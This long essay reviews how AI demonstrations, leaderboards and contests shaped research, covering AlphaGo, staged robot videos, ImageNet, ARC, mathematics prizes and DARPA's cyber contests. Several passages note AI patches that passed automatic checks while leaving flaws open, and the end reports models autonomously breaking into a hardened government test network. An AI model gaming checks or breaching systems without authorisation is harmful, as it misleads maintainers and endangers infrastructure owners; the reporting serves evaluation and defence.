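AlphaGo, a program from Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, in all three games. That July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who invests in Chinese AI companies, calls the match against Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending more on research.

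Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie lost. Two professors who advised the Chinese government gave the best testimony for a connection. They told the New York Times that the matches had spurred politicians to invest, according to a 2017 article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Chinese officials blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, so they certainly cared about his defeat.

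A longer timeline makes the claim less convincing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" programme |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year action plan for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes reports on AI policy |
| March 2017 | The Chinese premier's annual report mentions AI for the first time |
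| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

Experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the 2017 plan, according to *AI Policy and China* by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. They could hardly have started after the Ke Jie match in late May and finished by July, so the 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a more likely influence. But the government had already made AI a priority eight months before the 2016 match.

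Other explanations also fit the dates. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* describes growing policy support over the previous two years and finds evidence that China used American strategy as a reference point, so the White House reports may have mattered as much as the board game. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) observes that AI conferences had become common in China's leading cities by mid-2017. DigiChina's translators variously read the plan as a product of central planning and as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it.

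AlphaGo probably helped officials who already wanted a national plan to get one, perhaps sooner and with a larger budget. Kai-Fu Lee also says that investors responded to the government's call, and that China received 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so investors must have committed some of the money before then.

### Robots on television and video

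Companies have also used demonstrations to sell their machines. *The Politics of Mise-en-Scène Technologies* describes how Unimate, the first industrial robot, appeared on Johnny Carson's American television show in 1966. It played golf, conducted an orchestra and poured a beer, and its promoter, Joseph Engelberger, hoped that manufacturers would buy it. The appearance stunned the audience, but it evidently brought more attention than orders. General Motors had installed a Unimate five years before the show, and Engelberger's company did not make a profit until 1975.

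In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself through California streets. It opened with a caption about the person in the driver's seat: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who by then ran Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that engineers had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. One car hit a fence while the team tried to film it parking. Tesla's filing with California's vehicle regulator is a better guide to the technology at the time. Its test cars drove 550 miles autonomously in October and November 2016, and the system disengaged 182 times, or about once every three miles.

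The money in this case came from customers. When Tesla released the video, it had just begun selling a "Full Self-Driving" option for $3,000, on top of a $5,000 package, to people who expected the software to come later.

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, raised similar doubts. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of it folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's, and Musk added that Optimus could not yet do the task by itself. At a Tesla event that October, remotely controlled Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, but Tesla had not made this clear to the whole audience.

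Tesla's shares fell almost 9 per cent the day after it showed its robots and presented a driverless taxi, about which it gave few details. Uber's shares rose by about 11 per cent, which suggests that investors were mainly revising their view of Tesla's taxi business rather than reacting to the robots.

Investors lost far more on Nikola, an American company that planned to sell electric and hydrogen trucks. A video from January 2018 appeared to show its truck driving along a road. The truck could not move under its own power, so staff had towed it up a slope and let it roll down. In June 2020, the stock market briefly valued Nikola above Ford. Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if the shares fell, exposed the trick that September. General Motors had just agreed to take an 11 per cent stake and later backed out. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of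 fraud in 2022. The company filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and President Trump pardoned Milton the next month. The video was only one of many misleading claims, so it cannot explain the whole rise in the company's value.

An edited video can mislead viewers without making a false statement. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk with a person about drawings and objects as he moved them. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened its answers. Shares in Google's parent company rose by about 5 per cent the day after Gemini's launch, but Google had also announced strong benchmark scores, so the video's effect on the share price can't be isolated.

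Some robot makers have since become more open about remote control. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal reported that a person had remotely controlled the robot during every task she watched, and that it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X said its staff would guide the robot through chores it had not learned. In December the investment group EQT, which already had a stake in 1X, agreed to make up to 10,000 of the robots available to companies it owns. The agreement was not a firm order, but the disclosure evidently had not deterred an investor that could inspect the technology itself.

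In January 2026 Boston Dynamics showed a new version of Atlas walking across a stage at a trade fair in Las Vegas. The company said an engineer was steering it from nearby. Shares in Hyundai, the carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, rose sharply that month. Hyundai had also announced plans for a factory that could make 30,000 robots a year and a partnership with Google DeepMind, either of which would interest investors more than the demonstration.

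### Telling a demonstration from a test

Four questions catch most of the problems in these cases.

1. Who chose the conditions? The Georgetown team wrote its own sentences. A visitor who had supplied one new sentence would have learned more than from watching all sixty.
2. How many attempts did the makers need? A robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one good take in twenty. A video of the good take looks the same as a video of a robot that never fails.
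3. Who was in control? This covers remote operators, safety drivers and people who type prompts off camera. In November 2025 the Chinese company XPeng cut open the leg of its humanoid on stage because viewers suspected that there was a person inside. The cut ruled out a costume, but not an operator at a distance.
4. What did the makers leave out? Common omissions are failed runs, cuts, changes of speed and preparation that a customer could not repeat, such as mapping the route.

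AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol does well on all four criteria. The opponent chose his own moves, the two sides had fixed the number of games in advance, and AlphaGo lost one game in public. Deep Blue's match was almost as good. Both matches fairly tested skill at a board game, but IBM's experience with Watson shows that even a fair win may reveal little about performance on a different task.

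## How leaderboards and AI contests directed machine-learning research

The makers of a demonstration choose what people see, whereas on a leaderboard every entrant faces the same task and someone else holds the answers. American research agencies adopted this arrangement partly because they had stopped trusting what language researchers told them. John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, wrote in 1969 that people in speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Funding for the field shrank, and when DARPA returned to it in the 1980s, the agency's managers wanted numerical results they could check.

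### The common task method

In the common task method, an organiser gives all researchers the same examples with the right answers, such as recordings of speech and their transcripts. The organiser keeps other examples secret, tests each finished program on them and publishes one score, such as the percentage of words transcribed correctly. The secrecy matters because a program that simply stored the transcripts it was given would score perfectly on those recordings and fail on new ones.

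*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the shared data to Bell Labs in the early 1960s, where Highleyman and Kamentsky collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. A method of reading handwriting that had scored 78.4 per cent in its inventors' own tests scored only 19.6 per cent on the new data. Bledsoe, one of the inventors, then trained his program on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other ten, which was probably the first split into training and test sets. Highleyman posted copies of the data to anyone who asked, and warned that it was an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard.

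DARPA turned this habit into policy. Orr and Kang credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with introducing the method in 1986. Koch and Peterson (2024) say in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that his colleague Allen Sears proposed it in 1985 and that Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Sears wanted the winner to receive a grant and every team to share its methods. The standards institute NIST ran the tests as a neutral party.

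Two speech systems competed in 1987. Carnegie Mellon's system followed rules that people had written. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN's system won narrowly, and when five more teams joined the next year, the statistical approach won easily.

Researchers complained that the tests were like "being in first grade again", but they soon began to test their own systems every hour. Money does not explain all of this change, since some laboratories joined in without any from DARPA. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, cites the linguist Mark Liberman's remark that the cycle of training and testing was addictive.

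The winning idea, hidden Markov models, predated the contest. The models dated from the 1960s, and a group at IBM had applied them to speech since the 1970s, while many linguists dismissed them as crude engineering. The contest scores gave DARPA a reason outsiders could understand for backing the statistical approach. DARPA also chose the tasks and controlled much of the money, so it could have steered the field without a contest, though justifying its choices would have been harder.

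### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and held back about three million more for testing. Researchers outside companies rarely had access to so much data, which Orr and Kang count as a major attraction alongside the money.

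Netflix measured accuracy by squaring the error of each prediction, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so large errors counted for more than small ones. Cinematch scored 0.9525 stars, and the target was 0.8572, a reduction of less than a tenth of a star.

More than 50,000 people from 186 countries signed up for the Netflix Prize in about 40,000 teams, but only about 5,200 teams submitted a valid entry. The public leaderboard used half of the hidden ratings. Netflix judged the winner on the other half, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the public leaderboard. In July 2009, two teams tied with a score of 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, led by researchers from AT&T, won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

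Netflix never used the complete winning system, which according to Orr and Kang combined 104 algorithms. Netflix engineers later wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". The company had also launched streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, when they paused and what they abandoned. Predicting what would keep someone watching had become more useful than predicting how many stars they would give.

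Netflix benefited from the contest by adopting two methods from the team that won a $50,000 interim prize in 2007. One was a type of neural network. The other, matrix factorisation, gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. Together they brought the error down to 0.88, about three-quarters of the way to the target. Closing the remaining gap took the teams two more years and was of little value to Netflix, but they kept working on it because the contest awarded $1 million for reaching the target.

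The Netflix Prize popularised matrix factorisation and made rating prediction a standard research problem, just as Netflix was losing interest in it. Two researchers also identified some customers in the supposedly anonymous contest data by comparing it with public film reviews. In 2010, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest after a privacy lawsuit.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest had a much larger effect, although it offered no large prize. It ran from 2010 to 2017 (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Teams trained their programs on about 1.3 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. Each program then made five guesses about each new photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

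| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2.3% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stalled. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as nearly identical to LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. But AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers compared with LeNet's total of about 10,000. The team could train it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

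The leaderboard directly influenced Krizhevsky's work. He had written fast code for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of pictures, and after getting good results he spent a year tuning a bigger network for ImageNet.

Within two years, almost every team in the contest used the same kind of network. Koch and Peterson estimated how many AI papers dealt with each technique from 1993 to 2018, and found that work on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began growing rapidly in 2013. The number of papers on rival methods, such as support vector machines, stayed roughly flat. Those methods lost share as the field grew, but the totals do not show that researchers abandoned them. The contest seems to have steered newcomers more than established specialists.

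Companies competed to hire the people involved. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' start-up in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, and DeepMind in 2014. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a research laboratory. That same year, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep-learning conference, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, and Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Most of the growth in spending came long after the contest and had other causes, including the success of language models.

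### What chips and data would have brought anyway

Several of these changes had begun before AlexNet won. Andrew Ng and his students at Stanford had shown that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. A Swiss group used such chips to win a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. Google started its deep-learning team, Google Brain, that year, and by 2012 several companies had found that neural networks improved speech recognition. Chip makers were producing faster processors for gamers regardless of image-recognition contests.

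In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks like ImageNet its acceptance might have taken "many more years" or might still not have happened. The second possibility is hard to believe, because speech engineers were already switching to deep learning and companies had money to gain from better products. But the stigma in computer vision was real, and a widely respected test was probably the quickest way to overcome it.

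ImageNet's labelled photographs may have mattered more than the contest's ranking. No university group had assembled so many before, and Koch and Peterson explain that ImageNet's makers could afford to do so only by paying online workers very little. A technology company with millions of customers' photographs could have built a similar dataset but might have kept it private. On this evidence, the contest brought deep learning to computer vision perhaps a year or two early, and the public dataset let a university team rather than a company make the breakthrough.

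### What publication records show

The experiments on Kaggle found that leaderboards make people work more, but could not show whether they narrow what people work on. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for this narrowing in Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine-learning papers to the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text.

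For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality. If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of times that papers used each of n datasets, and x̄ is their average, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

multiplied by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, which papers use 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences add up to 360 and the lower half of the formula is 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction.

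That is the median Koch and colleagues found for 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language research, where people created more of their own datasets. In at least half of computer-vision tasks, at least 71.9 per cent of the papers that used a dataset had borrowed it from another task. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

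Whoever supplies a popular dataset gains some influence over what others improve. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government had entirely funded four of the eight leading datasets, which accounted for about a third of the uses. But Koch and colleagues did not test whether those funders changed anyone's research, and researchers have harmless reasons to share a dataset, since results on different ones are hard to compare. The study also counted datasets rather than ideas, and teams can try many different methods on the same dataset.

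### What companies chose to report in 2025

Since then, company announcements have become the main place where people learn which AI model is best. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release.

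The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American school pupils, which appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16.0 per cent. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it that way, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning.

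This need not contradict the concentration that Koch and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Academics have to use a test that reviewers recognise, while a company can pick the tests on which its model looks good. A benchmark steers rivals only if they all have to report their scores on it, so most of the 231 benchmarks probably had little influence outside the company that chose them.

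The few widely shared benchmarks could still have steered research despite serious faults. In July 2025 reviewers reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of the test came after that report. Baack and colleagues counted only the tests that companies advertised, and a company may train its models against quite different tests in private.

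### Puzzles that resist memorisation

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, told Koch and Peterson that companies kept spending more and more on small improvements and would eventually have to try something new. He had designed ARC, a test he published in 2019, to reward new approaches. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The hidden puzzles follow unfamiliar rules, so memorised answers should not help.

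The ARC Prize began in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. The largest award, $600,000, was for solving 85 per cent of the hidden puzzles within strict computing limits, and winners had to publish their code.

| Test | Earlier result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, first version | 33% before the 2024 contest | 55.5% at its end; 87.5% by OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC, second version | About 3% by o3 in spring 2025 | 24% by the 2025 contest winner; 84.6% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
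| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points by Google DeepMind in 2024 | 35 points each by Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025 |

The large companies worked outside the contest's limits. The model o3 used about 172 times as much computing to score 87.5 per cent as it did to score 75.7 per cent. Chollet had hoped to reward new ideas over spending, but the highest scores came from companies with both new ideas and money to spend.

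The contest did influence people outside those companies. Entries for its separate paper prizes rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, though the number of teams barely changed. Many entrants adopted a technique in which a program briefly retrains on each puzzle's examples before answering. The evidence that ARC caused the companies' advance is weaker. OpenAI included many of the public puzzles in o3's training data, so its researchers clearly cared about the test, but they had already released a model trained to reason at length about mathematics and code.

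ARC's organisers responded to rising scores by changing the task, as robot leagues do. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and the leading models at first scored below 1 per cent. The first two versions now leave little room for improvement, and *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026.

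### Mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems, worth seven points each, and requires full proofs. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created the $10 million AIMO Prize. Half the money was for the first publicly shared AI model to perform at gold-medal level in an approved contest, and the rest included smaller prizes for progress.

A group called Numina won the first of these progress prizes in 2024 with a model that solved 29 of 50 problems. An openly available model that the organisers used for comparison had solved three. A team from NVIDIA won the second prize by solving 34 of 50 harder problems. Because the sponsor insisted on openness, Numina released about 860,000 problems and solutions, which other researchers then used for training.

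Progress at the Olympiad itself was faster. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored one point below a gold medal, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, a new DeepMind model and one from OpenAI each reached gold level by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. That November the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that reached gold level on the same problems. DeepSeek was competing with other AI companies rather than for the AIMO fund, so open models would probably have reached the sponsor's goal without the prize. By late 2026 the Olympiad was too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

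Mathematics also became a focus in large part because it is easy to mark. Answers in AIME and AIMO's progress prizes are whole numbers, which a computer can check instantly. Developers can use the same check in training by letting a model attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that end in the right number. This method also reinforces wrong arguments that happen to reach the right answer, which an Olympiad judge would catch. Companies had good reason to train on checkable problems even without contests, but the contests supplied thousands of such problems and a result that the public could understand.

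### The case that benchmarks worked

Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asks why benchmarks led to progress even though researchers ignored statisticians' advice to lock away the test data. Researchers instead put it online and tested against it thousands of times, which should have produced programs that were good at one test and nothing else. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts most of the usual complaints about them but concludes that they have driven the field's progress.

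His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. When other researchers built a new test set for ImageNet using the original procedure, models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the better models mostly stayed ahead. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) assembled a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

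*Position* (2026) argues that the field should judge ideas instead of leaderboard gains. It cites research in which the winner often depended on which test the researchers chose, and random variation between training runs could be larger than the reported improvement. These findings can be consistent with the ImageNot results, because the designs in that experiment were years apart and differed a great deal, while a typical paper claims a small gain over last month's best result. A leaderboard can therefore be reliable for tracking progress over a decade but unreliable for comparing results a month apart.

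The ImageNot experiment compared only neural networks that people had developed for ImageNet. It shows that the leaderboard ranked those designs correctly, but it cannot show whether a method that nobody developed because it scored poorly at first would eventually have been better.

Hardt doubts that rankings will remain as stable as they were. Models now train on much of the internet, so a weaker model may win because it has seen similar questions in training. Rankings that combine many tasks can also change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. If a weak model C then joins, and ranks last on A's three tasks but between B and A on the other two, B's average stays at 1.6 while A's worsens to 1.8. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

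### The case that one score starves other ideas

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks turned AI into a monoculture. When researchers need a record score to publish, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. Before 2012, journals also valued programs that needed little data or that people could understand. Large neural networks need a lot of data and are hard to understand, but neither weakness affects an accuracy score. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that these networks are so opaque that scientists struggle to judge them except by their scores, which makes the benchmarks even more important.

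Lotfi and colleagues point to the period around 2000, when support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the standard tests and most researchers sensibly switched to them. A few, including Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, kept working on neural networks, with help from a Canadian programme that funded them from 2004 without requiring record scores. If everyone had followed the leaderboards, there might have been no AlexNet to enter in 2012. Lotfi and colleagues therefore think benchmarks have been more useful for exploiting existing ideas than for starting new ones.

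Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can list the ideas that were abandoned, so the survival of neural networks, which a leaderboard later made respectable, does not settle whether benchmarks do harm. They compare the problem to conservation, in which people protect species without knowing which will prove useful. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but they concede that computing costs and the influence of industry contributed, which makes this weak evidence against benchmarks in particular. The history is more convincing, because it shows that the scores of the time were a poor guide to the potential of a method that later proved superior.

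Leaderboards raise the most concern in research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and interpretability (explaining how the systems reach their outputs). People disagree about what counts as an aligned system or a good explanation, whereas they can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. Some mathematical definitions of fairness also cannot all be satisfied at once. A leaderboard introduced too early would push researchers towards whichever definition became popular first. It would also favour engineers over the philosophers and social scientists who might improve the definition.

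This objection is much stronger for some safety questions than for others. There is no agreed answer to whether a model's values are the right ones, but researchers can check whether a monitor notices a planted fault, so a leaderboard could rank monitors fairly. It is also unclear whether leaderboards have deprived safety research as a whole of support. Lotfi and colleagues list conference awards, company teams and government institutes devoted to it, all of which appeared while benchmarks dominated the field. Work that cannot yet produce a score, such as an attempt to decide what an explanation of a neural network should contain, is more vulnerable to neglect.

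One proposal would keep the leaderboards but have conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. A researcher with a new idea and a poor score could then publish it. Reviewers would still have to recognise a good idea without a score to guide them, which most of the field failed to do with neural networks around 2000.

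## The record of contests built to improve safety

Repairing software flaws is one kind of safety work that a contest can score. An organiser can plant flaws in a program, keep the list secret and count how many each entrant finds and fixes. DARPA has run two large contests in this field, and the second used planted flaws in real software.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016, and entrants' programs had to exploit flaws as well as find and patch them. More than 100 teams registered. Seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016, and DARPA had already paid each $750,000 for qualifying. Prizes in the final totalled another $3.75 million, including $2 million for the winner, Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. The programme reportedly cost about $55 million, so prizes made up roughly a sixth of it.

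In the final, each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies. Machines earned points for keeping their programs running, protecting them and attacking successfully, so DARPA was paying for skill in attack as well as defence. Mayhem malfunctioned for much of the second half, but its early lead was enough to win. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

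DARPA had the test programs written for a stripped-down operating system that nobody else used. This prevented attacks that worked in the final from harming real computers, but it also meant that the winning machines needed a lot more work before they could protect one. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won DARPA's next software contest, calls the event a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they crash. By 2025 it had helped fix more than 13,000 security flaws. Automated flaw-finding was therefore spreading without the contest. The contest's clearest results were ForAllSecure's product and the military contract that followed.

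### The AI Cyber Challenge

For its second contest, from 2023 to 2025, DARPA switched to real open-source software, choosing programs that hospitals, power plants and water systems depend on (DARPA, 2025). Teams had to build systems that found and patched flaws automatically, mostly with the help of commercial language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of access to their models for the final.

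The final offered $8.5 million in prizes, including $4 million for the winner. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, had also promised $2 million to each of the seven teams that got through the semifinal and $7 million to small companies at the start, for a total of $29.5 million. Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
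|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

The result in the last row is easy to miss because DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly says that teams in the final patched 68 per cent of the flaws they found, when they patched 68 per cent of all the planted flaws. On the correct figures, most of the improvement came from finding more flaws, and the systems became only somewhat better at repairing those they found.

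Some of the improvement may also have come from changes in the contest. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had first proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them. DARPA dropped this requirement for the final. The flaws were also different, and language models had improved a lot in the year between the two rounds, mostly for reasons unrelated to DARPA.

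### Why the winner won

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. The group includes people from three teams, including the winner, and from the company that ran the contest. ARPA-H helped fund the work. Despite these ties, they are frank about the contest's limits.

A patch earned 3 to 6 points and proof of a flaw only 1 or 2, because a patch saves a developer more work. The organisers also reduced the scores of teams that submitted a lot of wrong answers. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues quote fit the formula

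multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a team's submissions that are correct. A team that is right 90 per cent of the time loses almost nothing, while one that is right 40 per cent of the time loses 13 per cent of its points. This decided second place. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, was ahead of the New York firm Trail of Bits before the penalty, which cost it 16.3 points. It finished 8.7 points behind and received $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

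Team Atlanta, whose members came from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, almost 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to system breakdowns. The systems had to run unattended for about 143 hours, and one program, Wireshark, took up about a terabyte of disk space once prepared for testing. That probably explains why the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through.

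Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the same flaws in a laboratory to see how hard the task was. A conventional search like OSS-Fuzz's found 34 of the 63 flaws, and a simple patching program correctly repaired 31. They conclude that a system using only these methods would have finished in the top three if it had never broken down. The contest therefore rewarded reliable engineering at least as much as new ideas about security. That is reasonable for defence, because a tool that crashes on a large program will not protect it.

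Wrong patches are a more serious problem. In the two highest-scoring systems, 16 to 21 per cent of submitted patches were incorrect. General-purpose coding programs did worse in the laboratory, where experts found that 38 to 46 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations, and others changed what the program did. A maintainer who trusts the automatic checks may believe a flaw is gone when an attacker can still reach it another way.

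### Real flaws, costs and adoption

Teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. The one from the semifinal was in SQLite3, a widely used database (DARPA, 2024). DARPA initially counted 18 in the final, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later put the total at 25 flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA advertised an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a judgment on whether someone else's bug report was right. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what one user would pay, because the teams repeated each other's work, but it also leaves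 out two years of salaries. Neither number can be compared directly with a reward for a flaw in real software.

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, which is probably closer to the cost of finding a flaw, reporting it and having the project's maintainers deal with it.

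The operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori now sells its system, but it had agreements with "fewer than five" such operators when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed its researcher Tyler Nighswander. Some operators thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software came without readable source code. Zhang and colleagues add that the finalists' systems were designed for large rented computer clusters, whereas a volunteer maintaining a small open-source project may have one machine and no budget.

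The open-source requirement at least let people outside the teams adapt the systems. The contest's effect on flaw-finding in general is harder to judge, since AI companies would very probably have built models that find flaws anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at finding flaws. The finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools did similar work far more cheaply. They have an interest in saying so, but a cheap tool that anyone can inspect is a plausible benefit of the contest, because AI companies had less reason to give away complete systems that also test their own repairs.

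### The same skill in an attacker's hands

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the finalists' systems for attacks, but argue that publishing them favours defenders because the systems also make repairs.

The contest's results give a rough measure of that argument's limits. If a defender ran all seven systems on the 63 planted flaws before any attacker did, the systems would find 54 and patch 43, leaving 11 that an attacker with the same tools could find and that people would have to fix by hand. The gap was larger for the real flaws, of which the systems found 25 and patched 12. A patch also protects nobody until users install it, and infrastructure operators often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. Better flaw-finding therefore helps a software company that updates its product every week much more than it helps a hospital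 with ten-year-old machines.

Well-funded attackers can build their own systems, so keeping these ones secret would not have removed the danger. It would mainly have kept the tools from small projects and less skilled attackers. Whether secrecy would have been better depends on how quickly small projects would use the tools, and so far adoption has been slow outside the software industry.

General-purpose models have since made the contest's contribution to attacking skill look small. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its hardest simulated company network without a deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber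 test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer.

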